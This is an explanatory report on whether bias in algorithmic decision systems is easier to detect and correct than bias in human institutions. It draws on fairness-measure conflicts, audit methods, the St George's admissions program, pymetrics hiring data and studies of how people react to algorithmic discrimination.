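# Is biased AI easier to detect and correct than biased human institutions?

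## What counts as bias, as detecting it and as correcting it

Employers, lenders, courts and hospitals all have to choose between people, and they increasingly use software to help. In 2019 the economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued that bias is easier to discover and fix in algorithms than in people. Whether he was right depends both on whether anyone can find a bias and on whether anyone then removes it, and answering one question does not answer the other.

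Bias here means a systematic difference in how a decision-maker treats people from different groups who are alike in the ways that should matter to the decision. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, call this systemic bias when software reflects or worsens a social inequality. They distinguish it from inductive bias (the assumptions a learning program needs to generalise from examples) and sampling bias (training data that misrepresent the population). This report is about systemic bias, and the other two matter as possible causes of it.

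### Alike in what?

The definition doesn't settle what to hold fixed when comparing defendants, and that choice can change whether a decision counts as biased. A US bail judge, for example, decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail before trial, and is supposed to release most people while limiting the risk that they miss court or commit a new crime. Suppose the judge ignores race and goes by criminal record. Black and white defendants with identical files are then treated identically, so the judge is unbiased when the file is held fixed. But suppose police have arrested Black residents more readily for the same conduct. Among defendants who would cause no trouble if released, Black defendants will then have longer records on average than white defendants, and the judge will jail them more often. That makes the judge biased when true risk is held fixed, meaning what the person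 would in fact do if released.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) define bias as a difference in release rates between defendants of different races who have the same true risk. A raw gap in release rates is not enough to show this, because it may partly reflect real differences in risk. Adjusting for criminal record may hide bias, since the bias may operate through the record itself.

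Both standards are defensible. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) distinguish direct discrimination, the effect of group membership itself, from systemic discrimination, the effect that comes through other characteristics. Total discrimination is the sum of the two. They argue that researchers have to define "equally qualified" before they measure discrimination. In their experiment, hiring managers rated three sets of résumés for entry-level jobs. The first set had distinctively white names. The second had distinctively Black names and work experience drawn from the same distribution as the first. The third had Black names and the thinner experience that Black applicants would have after the discrimination documented in an earlier audit. Changing only the names made a small and statistically insignificant difference, so a researcher who compared only matched résumés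 would have found no clear evidence that these managers discriminated. Changing both names and experience lowered the ratings by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

US law has a doctrine that loosely fits each kind of comparison. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of group membership, and a claim of it generally needs evidence of intent. Disparate impact is using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group without sufficient justification. The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required every employee seeking promotion to have a high school diploma, which shut out most Black employees. The Supreme Court found this illegal, regardless of the company's motive, because the diploma had little to do with doing the job. Arnold and colleagues explain that under later rulings, even a rule that does predict performance can be illegal if another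 rule could reasonably achieve the same goal with less disparity. Lawyers call that other rule a less discriminatory alternative. The concept matters a good deal for software, where trying out another rule can be easy.

### Testing for bias

The cleanest test is the correspondence audit, an experiment that sends out matched applications differing only in a sign of group membership, such as a name. Because the researcher writes the applications, nothing else can explain a gap in replies. But the audit keeps the rest of the application the same, so it cannot catch the bail judge above or the Duke Power diploma rule. Researchers also cannot use it for high-stakes decisions made face to face, since they cannot, for example, send fictitious defendants to court.

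Where experiments are impossible, analysts use records of real decisions. They may compare loan approval rates for Black and white applicants after adjusting for credit score, income and savings. This "benchmark" comparison misleads if the lender also saw something relevant that the analyst did not. To avoid this problem, the economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which looks at how loans turned out rather than who got them. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender has presumably held minority applicants to a higher standard.

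The outcome test, which in lending compares how often accepted applicants from each group repay, can mislead. Imagine a lender that accepts every applicant with at least an 80% chance of repaying, whatever their group. In one group most accepted applicants have a chance near 95%, and in the other most are near 85%. The safer group will repay more often although everyone faced the same bar, and an analyst using the outcome test would wrongly infer discrimination against it. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. It arises because the average borrower is a poor guide to the borrower the lender only just accepted. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) shows that the outcome test could give misleading results in data on 4.5 million North Carolina police stops, and offers a replacement that estimates the bar and the spread of risk together. *A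 Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) takes up the same weaknesses in both the benchmark test and the outcome test. Arnold and colleagues note that the outcome test also cannot detect accurate statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker uses group membership as an accurate but forbidden predictor of risk.

The selective labels problem arises when the outcome needed to judge a decision exists only for some people. A jailed defendant has no chance to skip court, so nobody learns whether jailing that person was necessary. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes a similar problem in child welfare, where some outcomes appear only in cases that officials chose to investigate. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long studied the problem as verification bias, which occurs when only the patients whom doctors select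 for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis. The missing outcomes make both human judges and software harder to evaluate, and they also affect what software learns.

Bias in human decisions does not always bias a program in the expected direction. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, consider judges who set a higher bar for releasing Black defendants. The Black defendants they release are safer than the white defendants they release, and a program trained on released defendants will learn this. If the judges also knew things that are missing from the data, the program may favour the group that the judges disfavoured. That result depends on training the program on what defendants did. A program trained on the human decisions lacks this protection. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and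 algorithmic decision-making*, describes a British medical school that built a program from its old admissions files in the 1980s. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the admissions staff had.

The other problem is the proxy label, a measurable quantity that a model learns to predict in place of the one that matters. For example, developers use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, or health spending as a proxy for illness. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer that defines a good worker as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, live further out and depend on unreliable transport, they would be late more often and so be rated lower, however well they work. The bias would remain even if every prediction were accurate, because it comes from the choice of what to predict.

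### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with complete records, two honest analysts can disagree about whether a system is biased. Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 100 people to flag those likely to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 (80% of flags) | 16 (80% of flags) |
| Reoffenders the tool misses | 10 (20% of reoffenders) | 4 (20% of reoffenders) |
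| Harmless people the tool flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the tool misses reoffenders equally often in both. Yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that forces this. Write *p* for the share of a group that reoffends, *v* for the share of flags that are correct and *m* for the share of reoffenders missed:

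false alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

With *v* at 0.8 and *m* at 0.2, the last two factors multiply to 0.2 in both groups. The first factor is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the false alarm rates are 20% and 5%. This gap can arise without malice or bad engineering. Flagging 16 harmless people in group B instead of 4 would equalise the rates, but then only half of that group's flags would be correct, compared with 80% in group A.

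Chouldechova concludes that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose flags are equally reliable in both cannot also have the same false-alarm rate and the same miss rate in both, unless it never errs. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about three conditions for fair scores. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people scored at 30% reoffend. The people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should the people who do not. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning equal shares of people who reoffend. All three can come close to holding only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

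This conflict between fairness measures was behind the public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues say their result also applies to human decision-makers, but the conflict is harder to see there. Judges rarely write down a probability, so critics can seldom check whether defendants a judge considers 30% likely to reoffend do so 30% of the time. Publishing a score gives critics the numbers they need to show that it is biased by one measure or unbiased by another.

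The equal-risk standard of Arnold and colleagues compares people who would behave alike if released. By that standard, the tool in the table is biased against group A, even though its flags are equally reliable across groups. There are reasons to prefer this standard for bail, where the wrong to avoid is jailing a harmless person, but using it still means choosing which error counts.

### What detection requires

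Detecting a bias means showing that it exists, how large it is and which person, firm or system it belongs to. This requires an agreed measure of bias, a way to attribute the result, and access to decision records that include group membership.

A pattern of bias that shows only in workforce totals is harder to detect if nobody collects them. Since 1966 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, has required larger employers to report the demographic make-up of their workforce each year. It has used the data to guide enforcement and some investigations. In July 2026 its commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). The chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports encourage employers to discriminate in order to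 diversify.

Detecting bias also requires access to the evidence. A company may log every output of its software, while a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, without reasons. This is why Zuiderveen Borgesius says people find it difficult to assess whether an opaque system discriminated against them. An applicant rejected by a human recruiter is often no better able to tell. With software, though, there may be a log, and anyone who can compel its disclosure can study it.

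Attribution is the condition most easily overlooked. Bohren and colleagues describe a clinic where a nurse takes a patient's history, with some discretion over how to record the answers, and a physician then recommends for or against a cancer screening. If the nurse's notes are fuller for one group, a physician who treats identical files identically will still pass on the difference, and an audit of the physician alone would not detect it.

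### What correction requires

Correcting bias means changing the decision-maker in a way that reduces the bias in real use and lasts. Someone responsible for the decision must have both the power and a motive to make the change, and someone must keep checking that it still works.

An organisation may lack the power to correct a biased system, because it often buys one whose important design choices the supplier has already made. The motive to correct it may also be missing. Rambachan and colleagues offer two readings of a hospital algorithm that predicted costs when society wanted it to predict sickness. If the developers picked cost for convenience, pointing out the error might be enough. If cost was what hospitals and insurers cared about, the remedy is regulation.

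In the United States, the legal motive to detect and correct bias has weakened. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be discriminatory without intent (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The federal rule against credit discrimination dropped disparate impact effective July 21, 2026 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department called the EEOC's approach to disparate impact in employment unconstitutional. The opinion binds federal agencies, but private plaintiffs may still sue on the theory (Zheliabovskii, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, 2026). These changes apply to both biased diploma rules and biased software, and they most affect unintentional bias.

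Whether a correction works depends on what caused the gap. Rambachan and colleagues split a difference in average predictions into three parts: a real difference in base rates, a difference in how well the measured label captures the true outcome, and a difference in the model's estimation error. Better data and a better label can shrink the last two, but retraining a model will not change the base-rate difference, which exists outside the model. With people, the obvious remedy is to tell them about the problem, but the early evidence is discouraging. The hiring managers in the résumé experiment knew how past discrimination had produced the gap in work experience, and they still marked down the résumés that showed less of it.

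### A person, an institution, or an institution with an algorithm

The comparison also requires distinguishing biased people from biased institutions. Correcting a biased judge, recruiter or loan officer means changing that person's mind or habits. An institution, such as a court, firm or bank, also has rules, forms and files. It can drop a diploma requirement without changing anyone's mind, and its files can reveal a pattern that no single decision would.

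Zuiderveen Borgesius stresses that an organisation chose to give the task to the software, and that in many cases a member of staff, such as a bank employee with a credit assessment on the screen, still makes the final decision. That employee may accept the recommendation uncritically for lack of time or skill, or to avoid responsibility, and may overrule it for some applicants more than others. Testing the model by itself doesn't measure these effects, so the comparison that matters in practice is between an institution with the algorithm and the same institution without it.

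## The case that biased algorithms are easier to find and fix

In a *New York Times* column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compared two studies he had co-written. In the first, published in 2004, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, half of them under distinctively Black names. Those with white names drew 50% more callbacks. In the second, published in 2019, he and three colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to select the sickest patients for extra help, and found that its scores understated how sick Black patients were.

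He describes the résumé study as closer to a covert operation than to ordinary research. The researchers wrote a large bank of résumés, collected job ads every day, faxed out applications, set up phone numbers with voicemail and waited for employers to call. It took months to get any data. The health study required technical skill but no stealth, since the team needed only data and statistics. They in effect ran the algorithm on one patient after another, hundreds of thousands of times, and compared the results by race.

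Mullainathan concludes that discrimination by algorithms is easier to discover than discrimination by people. People give shifting explanations of their own behaviour and construct them afterwards, so a researcher has to stage real situations in which only race differs. With an algorithm, the researcher can make the same controlled comparison by feeding in the right data.

He also concludes that a biased algorithm is easier to fix. The résumé study found bias on average across employers but did not show that any one firm was at fault. Even if it had, someone would have to change how managers think, and he considered training against implicit bias modestly effective at best. The health algorithm had an identifiable flaw: it used spending to stand in for sickness. Its manufacturer had not intended the result and worked on a repair. Mullainathan's talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*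 (2019) adds that a manufacturer can roll out a corrected program widely, while nobody can correct each of the country's hiring managers.

Mullainathan ends the column with a portrait his family had taken at Sears when he was a boy, newly arrived in Los Angeles from India. The prints barely showed their faces because the makers had calibrated the equipment for white skin. He writes that a camera like that is much easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

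Comparing these two studies favours the algorithm, though. Mullainathan's team had inside access to it, which he said in the talk is very rare. Researchers usually have to audit algorithms from outside, much as he had audited employers. The two studies also measured different things. The résumé study isolated the effect of a name, while the health study compared patients who were equally sick. A test that changed only a patient's recorded race could have missed the health algorithm's bias, since the bias came through spending. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of unjustified disparity that analysts could apply to both people and software, which would make the comparison fairer.

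### Tracing a gap to a choice

Mullainathan makes the fuller argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), written with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the public policy scholar Jens Ludwig and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The paper concerns screening decisions, such as hiring or bail, where an institution chooses among candidates by predicting how they will turn out.

They argue that the law's main difficulty with human decisions is establishing what caused a disparity, such as a gap in who gets hired. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer offered statistics showing that the state imposed the death penalty more often when the offender was Black and the victim white. The Supreme Court rejected his challenge and required proof of discrimination in his own case. When people make the decisions, such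 proof rarely exists unless someone wrote down a motive.

An algorithm gives investigators more to examine than a human decision-maker does, because it involves two programs. The screener takes an applicant's details and returns a prediction, and the trainer produces the screener from past data. Before running the trainer, people must choose an outcome to predict, a set of inputs and a training procedure, which includes the past cases to learn from. The trainer then produces the screener mechanically, so Kleinberg and colleagues argue that any bias in the screener must have entered through one of those three choices. They concede that nobody can tell what a program will do by reading its code, which they call a mathematical impossibility. But an investigator can examine the data and run the program, and that may be enough to identify which choice introduced the bias.

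An auditor can first examine the outcome that a hiring screener predicts. A firm hiring data-entry staff could predict how much data people enter or how many hours they work, and differences in home life may produce a gender gap in hours. The auditor can rebuild the screener to predict another outcome the firm has on record and see whether the gender gap in its selections shrinks. If the firm says it chose to predict punctuality because it values punctuality most, it will also have to reconcile that claim with years of its own performance reviews.

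The choice of inputs can cause similar harm. Suppose an employer records which high school applicants attended but not how well they did there. Minority students in the United States attend lower-quality schools on average, and a screening algorithm using this data cannot identify those who did well despite their school. An auditor can compare the data the employer collects with what other firms in the industry collect.

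Firms have more opportunity to manipulate the training procedure. A firm could deliberately hire its least productive minority applicants for a while so that the trainer learns from their poor record. Comparing the training sample with the full pool of past applicants may expose this. A firm could also tamper with the training itself, but then an outside party with the same data should be able to train a noticeably more accurate screener.

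The paper's appendix turns this into an equation. Write *D* for the difference between two groups' averages. Let *f* be true productivity, *g* the outcome the designer chose to measure, *h* the prediction of that outcome from the inputs collected, and *t* the estimate of *h* that training actually produced. In slightly simplified notation:

*D*(*t*) = *D*(*f*) + [*D*(*g*) − *D*(*f*)] + [*D*(*h*) − *D*(*g*)] + [*D*(*t*) − *D*(*h*)]

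Suppose the screener scores one group 7 points higher on average, and the gap is 2 points in true productivity, 5 in the measured outcome and 6 in *h*. The choice of outcome then added 3 points, the choice of inputs 1 and the training procedure 1. The remaining 2 points, termed structural disadvantage, existed before the firm built the screener.

The equation is true by construction, since everything on the right cancels except *D*(*t*). It is useful because each bracket corresponds to a choice somebody made. But the designer does not know *f*, and the auditor usually doesn't either, so separating the first two terms requires a better measure of what the decision is supposed to be based on. In the health study, the researchers had such a measure because they could compare patients' illnesses with their costs.

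### Changing one fact and running it again

The other tool is the counterfactual query. An auditor changes one entry in a rejected applicant's file, runs the screener again and compares the two results. This can show, for example, whether the person would have received an offer with a high school diploma. The auditor can repeat the test for every applicant on file. It works because a stored screener gives the same result for the same file, whether the file comes from a real applicant or an investigator. Kleinberg and colleagues say the algorithm has no hidden agenda, because it optimises only what its builders told it to optimise.

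This kind of query can still miss bias. If race is not among the inputs, the auditor has no entry to change, yet the screener may be using neighbourhood or school as a stand-in for race. The auditor then has to compare whole groups, and must again decide what to hold fixed.

An investigator can ask a human manager whether Jamal would have got an interview if his name had been Brendan, but has no way to check the answer. The manager may lie, or may be sincere and wrong. In experiments by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. The researchers asked the subjects about this afterwards in every way they could think of, and the subjects denied that the other people had influenced them. The effect was visible only when the researchers compared groups, and such a comparison cannot establish why one manager rejected one applicant.

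Algorithms also make it easier to look for a less discriminatory alternative. The same data can produce many rankings of the same applicants, each with a different gap between groups and a different predicted performance. A court might learn that one ranking selects workers who are 1% more productive than another would, but cuts minority hires by 10%. The court would still have to decide whether the productivity gain justifies the reduction, but the employer could no longer be vague about the tradeoff.

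### Bias copied from people

Kleinberg and colleagues also claim that algorithms can expose bias in the human decisions they learn from. If a firm trains a program on its managers' past choices and the program picks mostly men, the result suggests that the managers favoured men. Amazon reportedly scrapped a hiring tool that disfavoured women. Mullainathan, who knew the case only from news reports, assumed the tool predicted how Amazon's own staff would treat a résumé. He said that scrapping the tool, which many people saw as a victory, left in place the hiring process that had produced its bias.

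He generalises too far when he says that a discriminating algorithm is a sign that the original process was discriminatory. That inference is reasonable when the program was trained to predict human decisions. But the health algorithm predicted spending, and its bias reflected unequal access to care and a poor choice of label, so it was not evidence that clinicians had been choosing patients unfairly.

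St George's Hospital Medical School in London, mentioned earlier, is a clear early case of copying. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial, recount that Geoffrey Franglen, a staff member, wrote a program to save work and make selection more consistent. He studied how the selectors graded applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from surname and place of birth. According to Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, the program gave negative weightings to applicants for being female and for being "non-Caucasian".

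Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, came across it by chance in November 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls passing an office where an administrator, William Evans, was processing applications, and noticing gender and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter the applicant as a white man, and the score was 19, which meant an interview. The same applicant scored 37 when entered as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. This counterfactual query took two changes on a screen. Franglen walked in, and when Collier confronted him, he replied that it used to be worse.

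Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body responsible for Britain's race discrimination law. The commission concluded that the school had discriminated illegally. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote it as saying that the program "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors". Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race, and that the school offered places to three people it had turned down.

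Comparing St George's with other schools supports Mullainathan in a way the commission's verdict alone does not. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, and Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring. Collier and Burke had already published an article accusing several other schools of racist and sexist selection. If those schools selected by hand, nobody could check for bias by running the same applicant through the process twice.

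But although the bias was very easy to demonstrate, the program ran for four years before anyone who saw it was willing to take it outside the school. By Collier's account, a senior committee reviewed the program before adoption and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. When Collier wrote to the Dean asking how the school selected students, the Dean told him he would not understand the program. The bias was also unusually easy to see in the code, because Franglen had put the penalties in himself. As Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, present-day systems often find such correlations in their training data automatically.

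### The conditions

The commission recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what such a program contains, and that application forms ask about racial origin so that someone could monitor the results. Kleinberg and colleagues set broader conditions. They write that proving discrimination will be easier with algorithms, "or at least it should be, and can be made to be", but firms would have to store every component, including the training data, and open it to examination and experiment. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

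Storage is cheap for a hiring model that changes once a year, but search engines and online advertising systems retrain so often that their owners may not keep enough records to reconstruct past decisions. The paper suggests that companies could be legally required to keep these records anyway, noting that after the 2008 financial crisis the US Congress required records of every transaction in a $400 trillion swaps market. Access is a separate problem, especially in government, where agencies often buy algorithms from companies that want to keep the details secret.

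In his column, Mullainathan also calls for a well-funded regulator with highly trained auditors, and says the United States did not have such regulation in 2019. In the talk, he said that if he wanted to discriminate and the law made him store everything, the first thing he would do is avoid using an algorithm. He meant this as praise for how much a stored algorithm reveals, but it also implies that a record-keeping rule for software alone could send the worst offenders back to human judgment.

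None of the four authors appears to have withdrawn the claim since. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) again argued that algorithms can potentially make discrimination easier to detect, given the right legal and regulatory changes, although as applied today they can increase the risk of it. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) drew lessons from algorithms already used in criminal justice and called for social scientists to help improve the tools used to build them. The joint work from 2019 and 2020 is mainly about detection. The main support for the claim that biased algorithms are easier to fix is Mullainathan's own column and talk, and the repair he describes there depended on a cooperative manufacturer.

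## The case that biased algorithms are harder to find and fix

Mullainathan's team could run the health algorithm themselves, and its manufacturer wanted to repair it. Some critics accept that audits like this are possible but doubt they will happen often. Vendors keep their systems secret, auditors see too little of them, firms choose which numbers to publish, and people tend to trust a computer's output. When many employers buy the same system, they share its mistakes. Other critics object to comparing an algorithm with a person, because an institution chose the algorithm, tuned it and decides when to overrule it.

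### Secrecy

Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that proprietary algorithms are hard to discover and scrutinize. She writes that US courts too often deny criminal defendants the source code of software that produced evidence against them. People harmed by a biased algorithm may not know they have grounds for complaint. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, accused Facebook of letting employers show job advertisements only to men. Plaintiffs were hard to identify because, as the group's lawyer explained, users don't know which ads they are not being shown.

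A firm may not know that its own algorithm discriminates. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, imagines a bank whose website decides automatically who gets a loan. If the system refused women more often than men, both the bank and its customers could fail to notice. Outsiders can sometimes find such a disparity without being able to explain it. He describes an experiment in which researchers simulated male and female internet users, and Google showed the simulated men more advertisements from a coaching agency that promised large salaries. Outsiders could not tell whether the advertiser or Google's software was responsible.

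Kleinberg and colleagues would answer that a court can order a firm to hand over a program but cannot get a reliable account of a manager's motives. A vendor's records can reveal a lot. For example, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by algorithms from one company, pymetrics. The company supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit, restrict or veto the research.

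But pymetrics volunteered, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access, as the European Union does for the largest online platforms. Secrecy is therefore a strong objection to the claim that biased algorithms are easier to detect today. It is a weaker objection to Kleinberg and colleagues' main argument, that they would be easier to detect under better laws.

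### What an outside auditor can see

Even an auditor with permission to test a system may not see enough of it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can study and change the model's internal numbers. Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, such as training data, source code and the developer's test results.

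In early 2024, outside audits of the leading AI systems relied mainly on black-box access. Casper and colleagues point out that no auditor can try every input, so the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. A developer who knows the test cases can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the flaw. An auditor who cannot separate the model from the filters around it may not know which part to fix.

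Kleinberg and colleagues' method of tracing a gap to one of the designers' choices is especially hard to use with only black-box access, which reveals none of those choices directly. An auditor who could only query the health algorithm would have had to guess that it was predicting spending.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but is more positive about what it can achieve. An auditor can easily query an AI system repeatedly, and the answers show how it would behave in practice unless the developer has tailored the system to the test, as Casper and colleagues fear. But anyone auditing human recruiters from outside also sees only inputs and outputs, and gets far fewer of them, because a recruiter would notice a thousand nearly identical applications.

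Vendors may say that deeper access would expose their models to theft. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that prevents copying, or work at a secure site under legal safeguards that other industries already use. These measures would make white-box audits safer for vendors, but someone would still have to make vendors agree to them.

### Choosing a flattering number

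Because fairness measures conflict, a vendor can publish a measure on which its system does well. It can also choose which data to include. The pymetrics records show how much the choice of data can matter, even for a company that tried to remove bias from each model it built.

US regulators often start with the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. A statistically significant ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. Across all the job applications it screened, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's own researchers had published similarly reassuring figures.

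Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio separately for each position, since US guidelines apply the test job by job. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. Pooling positions can hide such gaps because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the model for one job recommends 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants, a ratio of 0.67, and the model for another job does the reverse. Across both jobs, each group has 100 recommendations from 200 applications, so the ratio is 1.

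Existing checks could easily miss this. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of the company's models and confirmed that it had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to recommend pooling data across employers.

The position-level figures are a reason to investigate but do not prove bias. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not compare equally able people. They also did not know the race of about 60% of applicants, so they probably undercounted the affected positions.

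Mullainathan's side can reply that the flattering figure was easy to overturn once outsiders had the records. Sorting the same data by job was enough, so nobody had to run a new experiment. An employer that relies on human recruiters can also pool its figures to look good, and it may have fewer records to check them against.

### One system, many employers

An applicant rejected by one biased recruiter can try another firm, where the recruiter may judge differently. The applicant loses that second opinion if both firms use the same software, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls the feared result outcome homogenization. In the extreme case, every company accepts or rejects the same people. The paper proposes that outcomes will become more alike as systems share more components, such as training data or an underlying model. Firms could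 therefore share errors without buying identical products.

The pymetrics data allowed a direct test. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. It reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session can count against them at several employers.

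Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the four decisions were independent, only about 3% of people would be rejected from all four. Bommasani and colleagues used a more exact baseline, built from each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications per person they examined, more people were rejected everywhere than this baseline predicted. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten.

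They contrast this with an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US employers and found that repeated rejection was about as common as chance would predict. But Kline and his colleagues made their applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent recruiters working independently would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Some of the repeated rejection at pymetrics may therefore reflect agreement about ability rather than a shared error, but it is impossible to tell how much from the data.

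Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the fear of exclusion is mistaken in a more basic way. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate goes without a job however the firms rank them. When the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out, whether or not the firms share a ranking. Whether sharing makes it more likely that a whole racial group is excluded depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranked one group or another at the bottom, sharing one would guarantee that a group was excluded, while using several might not. If no algorithm did so, sharing one would not exclude any group, but several different rankings could still combine to exclude one.

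They add that monoculture might make discrimination easier to detect and eliminate, because hiring outcomes would follow directly from a single ranking. When firms use different algorithms, outcomes also depend on how those algorithms interact and which firm hires first.

The argument about exclusion assumes a fixed number of places, which is reasonable for jobs but not for much of medicine. A second doctor who catches the first one's mistake does not take a correct diagnosis away from another patient. If two hospitals share an algorithm that makes the mistake, the patient loses that chance of having it caught, and nobody gains. Hedden and Raghavan accept a related point, that several different algorithms, each as good as the shared one, can do better together because they make different errors. Firms might recover that benefit by combining them into one system, but it is unclear whether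 this is practical. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Raghavan and Kleinberg had modelled each firm's choice between a more accurate ranking that its competitors also use and a less accurate one of its own.

Shared software also lets researchers test the same people against hundreds of hiring models, which they couldn't realistically do with hundreds of human recruiters. A pymetrics model gives the same score whenever it receives the same game results, so the company could run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, including those for jobs they had never applied for. All 939 people with usable results passed at least 52 models. Bommasani and colleagues then simulated people who applied only to jobs connected to their own through shared applicants. These people needed 25 applications before fewer than one in a thousand was rejected everywhere, compared with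 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### How people react to biased software

People are also less likely to challenge bias if they trust its source. Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, argue that algorithmic bias is harder to detect and contest because algorithms appear scientifically objective. In the study *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision saw it as fairer and accepted it more readily when it came from AI rather than a person. That could reduce complaints, which are one way investigators learn of a problem.

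In the hiring experiment *Michael is better than Mehmet*, 130 participants received biased recommendations from an algorithm, and 76 of them did not notice the bias. As a group, the 130 still rated the algorithm as less fair and less objective than participants with an unbiased version did. Both groups received their recommendations from an algorithm, so the comparison does not show whether people would have been better at spotting bias in a colleague.

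In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues studied how people react once bias has come to light. In their main experiments, participants read about a company that hired almost no women because its first-stage screener gave them low ratings. Some read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and others that it was an algorithm. The table gives participants' average ratings and the size of each difference in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, where 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium). The Norwegian participants read a similar story about their own company.

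| Participants analysed | What they rated | Algorithm | Human | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 in the US | Objectivity of the screener (0–100) | 51 | 25 | 1.04 |
| 230 in the US | Prejudiced motive (0–100) | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| 770 in the US | Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
| 155 technology workers in Norway | Outrage at the discrimination (1–7) | 6.2 | 6.6 | 0.34 |

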